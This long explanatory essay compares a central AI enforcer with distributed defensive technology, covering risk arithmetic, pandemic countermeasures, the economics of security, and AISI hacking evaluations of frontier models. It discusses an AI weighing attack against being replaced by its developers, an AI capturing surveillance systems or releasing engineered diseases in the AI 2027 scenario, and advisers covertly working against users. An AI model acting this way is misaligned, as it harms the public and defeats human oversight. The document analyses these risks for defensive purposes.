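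The last danger is lock-in, when a bad regime becomes permanent. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian states have struggled to last because of succession, since they must either expose future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and an AI ruler that never dies would not need a successor. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not move somewhere else. Robin Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, came to see a competent world government with bad values as the most worrying possibility.

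In an invented example, the enforcer carries a 10% risk of disaster when it takes power and a constant 0.1% a year afterward, while the distributed world's risk starts at 1% a year and halves every thirty years.

- After a century, the chance of catastrophe is about 19% under the enforcer and 32% in the distributed world.
- The enforcer stays ahead until about year 330. After that its risk keeps climbing, while the distributed world's levels off at 35%.
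- If the distributed hazard halves every ten years instead, its total is only 13%, and it is ahead within the first century.
- If the enforcer's yearly hazard also halves every thirty years, its total levels off at 14%, and the slower distributed world never overtakes it.

A central enforcer does not automatically end the risk. It could still be the better choice if the yearly risk in a distributed world starts high and falls slowly, since much of the total risk then comes in the decades the enforcer would cover. The comparison also has to include the chance that a distributed world ends up under a hegemon nobody chose.

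### When nobody knows the hazard

These calculations all assume a known hazard, but nobody knows the true hazard for either kind of world. The chance of survival should be calculated for each possible hazard and the results averaged. Averaging the hazards first gives too low a figure. Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 2% or 0.01% a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 56%, but using the average hazard of about 1% would give 37%. Over a thousand years, the chance is 45%, but using the average hazard would give almost no chance. Uncertainty about whether defense can win therefore doesn't make the long run hopeless, because most of the hope comes from the possibility that the hazard is far below the average.

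People who had survived that century should also raise their probability of being in the safer world from 50% to 88%. Their estimate of the hazard would fall sharply even though the actual hazard had not changed. Supporters of a distributed plan could easily mistake that drop for evidence that their defenses were improving.

Survival alone is weak evidence that a risk is small. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 3.7%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going eight decades without one. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of survival. Finding out sooner requires testing the defenses directly and studying near misses.

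Very low risk estimates can also be far too low because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis finds that a defense leaves a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the yearly risk is really 1%. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then about 0.64%, some 64 times what the analysis implies, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Plans for an enforcer have the same problem, since a proof that an AI will stay aligned can also contain an error.

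Gan looks for promises that would hold even if safety research turned out to be less productive than expected. In the paper's scenario, the final AI's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the permitted level. Reducing it to that level would take at least 17 months with all of the laboratory's computing power devoted to safety, if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The laboratory has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. A regulator with authority over the laboratory could at least extend the deadline once it learned this, but in a distributed world every rival would also have to agree to wait.

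## How defensive technology could replace enforcement, and who would build it

The yearly risk in a distributed world can fall without anyone policing that world, as long as a growing share of attacks fail. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that technology could bring this about. He wants defenses that "armor the sheep", making people, buildings and computers hard to harm whoever the attacker is, rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding potential attackers and stopping them before they act, which for a technology as widespread as AI means watching nearly everybody.

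He objects to the hunt for two reasons. Without a hegemon, countries would have to hunt in one another's territory, and each would see the others' preparations as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over a central system of surveillance and force and turn it against the people it was meant to protect, whereas defensive equipment such as an air filter is much less useful to whoever captures it.

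### What the armor depends on

Buterin's defenses need many local authorities in charge of physical security, systems that an AI cannot hack all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. Some countries have national police commands and others have local forces, but AI will probably force all of them to rebuild their policing. Governments could get lazy and all depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or they could combine open-source technology with systems they develop themselves. If they all bought the same system, an attacker who compromised it could disable every country's defenses, even if each country commanded its own police.

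Buterin disagrees with the many pessimists who consider defense against hacking and manipulation hopeless. He expects software security to favor defenders eventually, because developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on their code before they release it. But he concedes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. His conditions therefore come close to assuming that power is already distributed, and defensive technology helps more to preserve that distribution than to create it.

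Defenses don't have to be perfect to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose the AI expects to get 90% of what it wants by waiting, and would lose everything if an attack even partly failed. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of complete success is above 90%, so defenses that lower this chance from 99% to 80% would deter it. But if the AI expected its developers to replace it next month and leave it with 10% of what it wants, the same defenses would not deter it, because it would attack even with a 20% chance of success. Partial defenses also do little to deter a group that wants mass death and would regard partial success as a victory.

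Kokotajlo agrees that defending against threats is better than hunting them down where both are feasible. But he points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone enough body armor to be safe would be impractical. He would decide case by case, and he thinks defense is not enough for superintelligence. In his view, weaker AIs might be allowed to have bad goals, but the most powerful ones must always be aligned.

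The comparison with murder shows that armor has limits, but policing works better against murder than it would against a worldwide catastrophe. Police can catch a murderer after the crime, which prevents that person's next murder and discourages others. After a worldwide catastrophe there may be nobody left to investigate, so police would have to catch every attacker in advance, which takes far more surveillance.

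Distributed plans can still include some searching for attackers, since each country can police its own territory. They can also use checkpoints, which fall between this kind of enforcement and defensive technology. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and rules that require suppliers to verify their customers. These checks monitor one step that an attacker might need, rather than the whole population.

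### The arithmetic of a pandemic

In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. In response, Buterin proposes three layers of protection that he roughly guesses would reduce the spread of airborne disease by 10 to 20 times. Cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that detect infection within hours, so that people can isolate, would cut it by a factor of 3. Boosting the immune defenses of the airways would cut it by a further factor of 1.5.

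These factors multiply to 18. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak dies out if the number stays below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of about 15 where nobody is immune. Dividing 15 by 18 gives 0.83, so even measles would stop spreading.

That assumes the measures work everywhere. Suppose they cover only the places where 60% of transmission happens. The other 40% still produces 0.4 × 15 = 6 new infections per case, and the covered part adds 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5, for a total of 6.5. The table compares this with a disease that starts at 3 new infections per case, roughly the figure for the original strain of Covid.

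| Share of transmission covered | Disease starting at 15 | Disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.17 |

To stop the disease that starts at 3 new infections per case, the measures have to cover about 71% of transmission. To stop the one that starts at 15, they have to cover almost 99%, which would include nearly every home, bus and bar. Stronger measures can't make up for missing coverage, since even perfect protection of 60% of transmission would leave the second disease at 6 new infections per case. In Buterin's story about 2042, 60% of people following the protocol is enough because air filters have already greatly reduced transmission.

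The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The three factors multiply. In reality they may overlap, since cleaner air at work adds nothing for someone who is already isolating at home.
- Everyone mixes evenly. If people who refuse the measures mostly meet one another, an outbreak can continue among them even when the average is below 1.
- People keep complying for as long as the outbreak lasts.
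- The disease spreads through the air and stays the same, whereas an attacker could design one that gets around these measures.

Reducing transmission without stopping an outbreak is still useful. It slows the spread, which gives people more time to make vaccines and reach shelter.

### What the measures have achieved so far

Germicidal lamps use ultraviolet light to inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air. Conventional lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually enclose them or direct the light away from people. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, 222 nanometers. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, this light barely penetrates the living cells of the skin and eyes, so it can shine directly into occupied rooms.

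Both types work well in laboratories, but results from real buildings are much less impressive. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in four Australian care homes. The researchers installed conventional ultraviolet appliances in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. Each home had two matched zones. In each cycle, the appliances ran for six weeks in one zone and stayed off in the other, then the zones swapped. Over more than two years, residents had 227 respiratory infections with the appliances on and 248 with them off.

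That is a reduction of about 9%, but the uncertainty ranges from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase, so the trial's main result was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and an effect that large now looks unlikely for this setup. A second analysis, which they added later because the trial had run for so long, found 12.2% fewer infections per week. This result was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence because they had not planned the analysis from the start.

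*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from far-UVC lamps in Danish care homes. A home with lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than ten homes without lamps. But a home with lamps in both the common rooms and the residents' rooms had only 31% fewer, with an uncertainty range from a large reduction to a doubling. It is hard to see why extra lamps would make the treatment less effective.

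The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and they tested each version of the treatment in only one home. Staff in the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, more often than staff in most of the other homes. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from bacteria that people already carry. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend a randomized trial.

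A systematic review of air treatment found no clear evidence that it reduces respiratory infections, but the review's trials took place in private homes, an office building and a hospital ward rather than in care homes. Better evidence may come from a French trial described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. Its researchers put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and fitted some with hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so that nobody in the homes could tell which devices were working. The trial's second and final winter period was due to end in April 2026.

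So far, these trials don't support Buterin's factor of 4. If cleaner air cut transmission by only 9%, its factor would be 1.1, the three factors together would come to about 5, and measles would still have a reproduction number of 3. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the Australian trial left bedrooms untreated and residents could catch infections there. But a real program would also have to treat the places where people spend most of their time, and the Australian homes used 179 appliances for 380 beds even without treating any bedrooms.

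Pathogen sequencing reads the genetic material in air or wastewater to give earlier warning of an outbreak, rather than directly preventing infections. Standard PCR tests look for known sequences, so Buterin wants methods that can also detect a virus nobody has seen before. This matters most for a disease that spreads without symptoms, since doctors wouldn't notice it. If infections double every three days, detecting the disease 15 days earlier means responding when there are 32 times fewer cases. His factor of 3 from testing also depends on early detection, because nobody can make a test for a new virus until someone has found it.

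Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks as one way to absorb a biological attack. But they found little concrete evidence on how well such resilience measures work against AI-related threats, and many are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated.

### Defense against persuasion

An AI could also defeat defensive technology by convincing people that they don't need it, or that anyone who builds it is a criminal. Buterin would counter this with a more fragmented internet, where no single channel reaches everybody, and with the AI advisers he proposes for officials. Ideally, everyone would have an adviser on their own device that serves their interests and is only slightly less intelligent than the AI trying to persuade them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumors. Existing demand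 for protection from scams could fund better versions.

Checking a link is much easier than judging an argument from a system smarter than the checker. Kokotajlo objects that in the darker ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so the adviser itself could be working against the people it advises. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests that people may not need to build a fully aligned adviser in time if they can find a way to test whether an AI is aligned.

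### Why separate actors protect too little

Even if all these defenses worked, someone would have to install them, and each actor pays for its own protection while many of the benefits go to others. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied an especially difficult version of this problem, in which other people's carelessness makes an actor's own precautions less valuable.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, imagine two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 0.1 chance of losing a plane to a bag that it checked in itself. It also has a 0.2 chance of losing one to a bag transferred from the other airline, if that airline doesn't screen either. The loss is 1,000, and a second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to it. Screening removes the risk from an airline's own bags but not from transferred ones. If it costs 95,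 each airline's expected costs are:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| This airline doesn't | 100 | 100 + 180 = 280 |

Screening is cheaper for an airline if the other airline also screens (95 instead of 100), but more expensive if the other doesn't (295 instead of 280), because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines screening and neither screening are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither airline can gain by changing its decision alone. The two can get stuck without screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, when both could be paying 95.

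What happens depends on the cost of screening.

- Below 80, each airline screens whatever the other does.
- Between 80 and 100, the two equilibria exist, and each airline screens only if it expects the other to.
- Between 100 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Trust would solve the problem only within a fairly narrow range here. Over the much wider range above it, an airline has a reason to stop screening even when it is sure the other airline will continue.

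The problem gets worse when one failure can spread to everybody. A bag can destroy only one plane, so having ten airlines instead of two barely changes the results. But a hacker who gets into one computer may be able to reach all the others on the network. With ten computers and the same probabilities, an owner would pay at most about 13 for protection if the other nine were unprotected, compared with 100 if all nine were protected. An AI that copies itself from machine to machine would create the same kind of problem.

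In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar conclusion about financial firms that use AI agents. In their model, firms spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far one firm's failure can spread. Their numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They recommend limiting how much the firms depend on any one AI model, because a flaw in a shared model would affect all of them at once. This supports the variety that Buterin wants, but it also suggests that firms left to themselves won't provide enough of it.

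Pandemic protection has a different problem. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a vaccine becomes less valuable to a person as more of their neighbors get one, because the disease has fewer ways to reach that person. Some people therefore get vaccinated and others rely on them. Air filters and masks probably work similarly. Adoption would start more easily than it does for luggage screening but would tend to stall before reaching everyone, and stopping a disease like measles takes almost complete coverage.

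### Goods that depend on the weakest member

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, if each landowner on an island builds one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest point. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. A vaccine design is close to this, since one successful laboratory can supply it to the whole world.

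Distributed plans need some defences that are weakest-link goods, meaning they are only as strong as their weakest part. DNA screening is one, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check its orders. Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories is another. Bengio and colleagues describe how repairs can also depend on the weakest part. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because the roads and railways weren't working well enough to get staff there.

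One advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody gains by leaving the work to others. A landowner who builds a low stretch of flood wall gets flooded along with everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute one after another. As the theory predicts, people relied on others least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. A small group whose members can see one another's contributions may therefore provide weakest-link goods quite well.

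The world's DNA suppliers and laboratories are much harder to coordinate. They can't all watch one another, and some would hardly suffer if they cut corners. Nobody knows how much protection is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which a group had to reach a certain level of contributions without knowing exactly what it was. This uncertainty was especially damaging for weakest-link goods, where others can't make up for one low contributor.

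### Ways to pay for the armor

When screening costs between 80 and 100, each airline will screen only if the other does, so subsidizing one can be enough to get both to screen. At a cost of 95, a subsidy of slightly more than 15 brings one airline's cost below 80, so it screens whatever the other does. The other then screens without a subsidy, because 95 is less than 100. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip everyone else in this way is also the cheapest to subsidize. In a distributed plan, a few large countries or cloud companies might be enough to tip the rest.

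If screening costs 150, paying one airline to screen won't persuade the other to do the same. Each needs a subsidy of at least 50 to make screening worthwhile, even when the other is screening, and somebody has to keep paying both. A tax on airlines that don't screen would have the same effect, but it requires a government with authority over them.

Insurers reward careful customers with lower premiums. But an insurer normally pays for its own customers' losses, whoever caused them, so the discount doesn't reflect the protection a customer gives to others. An insurer that covered every airline would have a reason to include that protection in its discounts. A world with no single actor in charge could come close to this if countries pooled their insurance, though a global insurer with no competitors would have considerable power.

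Liability makes careless people pay for the harm they do to others, and Buterin proposes holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment. But Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held someone liable for another's losses because that person had failed to invest in protection. Causes are also hard to trace. Investigators might identify a hijacked data center from its records, but they could hardly prove that a particular office without air filters had started an outbreak. And nobody can collect damages after civilization ends, so liability has to work through smaller, earlier accidents.

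Clubs can set standards without a world authority. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen luggage, and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to connect to data centers that fail a security test. This works when outsiders need something the members control. It would put little pressure on a country with its own chips and network.

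Some defenses have no obvious customer. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that removing central points of control also removes many of the usual ways of making money. Several grantees of Balvi, his philanthropic fund, are building businesses on open-source technology, but he thinks other important projects will need continued support, and he has helped design three methods for distributing it.

- Quadratic funding adds money from a shared pool to small donations, and rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. In its basic form, a project's share depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred gifts of $1 therefore count for a hundred times as much as one gift of $100.
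- Retroactive funding pays for work that has already turned out to be useful. In the version run by Optimism, a blockchain project, a small group of experts decides.
- Deep funding asks human jurors to compare two projects' contributions to a third. AI models then extend these judgments to thousands of other comparisons, and the method favors the models that agree best with the jurors.

Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding can turn into a popularity contest in which software that everybody depends on but nobody sees gets nothing, and that small expert panels tend to favor people they know. Deep funding is his attempt to fix both problems. But all three methods only help divide money among projects, and someone still has to provide it.

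Bengio and colleagues list several recent commitments to resilience.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on marking AI-generated media, and public education |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Small grants for protecting societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
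| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion (pledged) | Several causes, including technical work on resilience |

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than the rest, but only part of it is for resilience. Most of the smaller sums go to education and economic research rather than to defenses against threats such as engineered viruses. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the Stargate data center project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Much of the money for defenses also comes from AI companies. A plan meant to work even when a leading company's AI is dangerous shouldn't depend too heavily on that company's donations.

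### Whether anyone builds defenses in time

Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses before they need them. In a discussion of Buterin's essay, which he had not yet read, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses against the next pandemic.

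Airline security suggests that an actor that feels threatened will protect itself without waiting for others, but that the others may not follow for many years. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bag containing it had started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. In the December 2002 version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal report that the Israeli airline El Al was still the only one that screened bags transferred from other airlines. El Al had unusually good reasons to expect an attack.

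Buterin replies in part that AI will make defenses much faster to build. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a fair objection to a scenario in which only the attacker benefits from rapid progress. But slow construction was not why airlines failed to screen transferred bags. Building owners would still have to want the filters, and governments would have to approve them.

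In the same discussion, Tom Davidson argued that employees of the leading AI company would want it to develop defenses because they don't want to die, although he thought the company was unlikely to put in enough effort. Kokotajlo replied that most people today don't want a few AI executives to hold enormous unaccountable power either, yet they haven't made the companies adopt better ways of governing themselves. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that pressure from most of civil society together with the US government would have a substantial effect, while pressure from a few nonprofits would have little.

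Where accidents are frequent, self-interest may be a more reliable motive for defense than fear. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson expects AI failures to become a normal cost of doing business. A country that limits its losses could then overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because its advantage depends on the benefit left after the damage. If he is right, companies and states will pay for backups and emergency plans without anyone forcing them. Some of these would also help in a much larger disaster. But preparing for frequent accidents doesn't give anyone much reason to stock a shelter or install germicidal lamps against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

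Governments could give developers a reason to build a defense by promising to buy it before it exists. Such an advance market commitment might offer a fixed price for the first million germicidal lamps of a design that halves infections in a randomized trial. One country could do this alone, and everyone else could then buy the same lamps. But the buyer has to know in advance what to ask for. That is fairly easy for airborne disease, but few people would have thought to order a treatment for AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

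## What AI-driven hacking and defense have shown so far

Companies have a reason to pay for computer security now because hackers attack them every day, whereas few people will pay for protection from a biological virus that doesn't exist yet. AI already helps both attackers and defenders, so computer security is the first field where people can see how well the distributed approach works in practice.

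### Two predictions about software

Buterin's prediction that developers will use AI to remove flaws before release depends on who has the best tools. In *My response to AI 2027*, he accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find plenty of holes, so equally good tools have to be openly available. Even then, he expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are hard to state precisely, and others to survive in programs where security hardly matters. He argues that neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. For those, he relies on keeping the critical code small and isolated and on hardware that people can verify.

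The pessimistic argument starts from the software that people already use. Much of it is old, some devices will never get another update, and owners can take weeks or months to install the updates they do get. An attacker also needs only one way in. If a system has 100 serious flaws, and its owners have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it, there is still a 63% chance that an attacker finds at least one before it is fixed. With only ten flaws, the chance falls to about 10%, so it helps to keep the critical code small. It also helps to have several independent layers of defense. If each of three layers has a 63% chance of having a hole, the chance of a way through all three is about 25%.

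Both arguments could be right, since software might become very secure after a dangerous transition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects roughly this. The disagreement would then be about how long the transition lasts and who is unprotected during it.

### How well AI can attack a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses two kinds of hacking test. In short tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In "ranges", it has to work its way through a simulated company network over many steps.

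AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each short task, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a deliberately small computing budget, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

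AISI can't say whether those two models began a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The table shows how often models completed the ranges from start to finish.

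| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
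| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But the target was easy because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

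AISI's Zero Energy cyber range was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, left no deliberate route in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, according to results AISI published on December 1, 2026. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

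Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026)).

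The low price could also help defenders. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have the same model attack its network, if the developer gave the company access to a version without the safeguards. The company would then have to close every route the model found, because a criminal would need only one.

### Who got the strongest models first

OpenAI began planning special access for defenders in late 2025, after its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in code and proposes fixes, and a trusted-access program for qualifying users. In 2026 OpenAI made a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, available only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns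 AI Safety Institute*.

In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology firms, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, but not to the public. Anthropic explained that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It later admitted that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. The program then expanded to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

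Almost everyone still lacked access to Mythos Preview. Outsiders benefited when a partner fixed software they also used, such as a web browser. But a hospital could not use the model to check the custom-built software it depended on unless the hospital was one of the roughly 200 organizations with access. In May, the Dutch government raised concerns about the model's ability to carry out complete attacks on its own (Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*).

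Foreign defenders' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University mention that the United States imposed export controls on the models and then revoked them.

### Finding flaws became easier than fixing them

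The best support for Buterin's prediction comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) says that this happened before release, as Buterin predicted.

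There are still flaws left to find, though. Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 more in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025, but over 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. These numbers don't show whether software is getting safer, because the tools for finding flaws have also improved.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month. Fixing them was much slower, especially in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average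 can only include fixed flaws, so the typical wait is probably longer.

The next table covers flaws of every severity that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
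| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws fixed doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three. The true backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than 4,458, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without having people check them first, and some of those are mistakes. Other reports are too recent for a fix to be due, since the industry's usual deadline is 90 days. Anthropic also had a backlog of flaws to review, since people had checked only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidates.

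Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic's first announcements suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers had also fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

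In a November update covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. The ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates. False reports take volunteers' time away from fixing real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity.

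Companies with paid staff did much better at fixing flaws than open-source projects. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process.

OpenAI's largest published scan shows how cheap it has become to find software flaws. In mid-October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of the Linux operating system. Hackaday reports that the search produced 948 working demonstrations of how someone with a limited account could take full control of a machine. Each cost about $1,279, while a well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting fixes, starting with the most serious.

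In Hirshleifer's terms, finding flaws in shared software is close to a best-shot good, because one company's scan can help everyone who uses that software. Fixing the flaws doesn't work that way, because each project has to accept a repair and each owner has to install it.

### What happens after a fix exists

A published fix also helps attackers, who can study what it changed. In November, Google and its security firm Mandiant reported that at least one hacking operation could turn a newly released fix into a working attack without human help (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). This puts people who install updates slowly in more danger than before the fix came out.

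Linux's developers had released a fix for one serious flaw by mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed. Details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, which run much of the web, leaked while developers were still preparing fixes, so they had to release the fixes early (Hackaday).

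Haigh recommends dealing with flaws within hours rather than days, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can update or monitor properly, though this is hard when a system runs a power station. Installing updates in a hurry is also risky. A Microsoft security update in April could send some servers into a restart loop. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished testing them, so each customer has to decide whether a bad fix or a late one is more dangerous.

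Some suppliers have adapted. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027, which should keep many old computers from becoming permanent targets (Hackaday).

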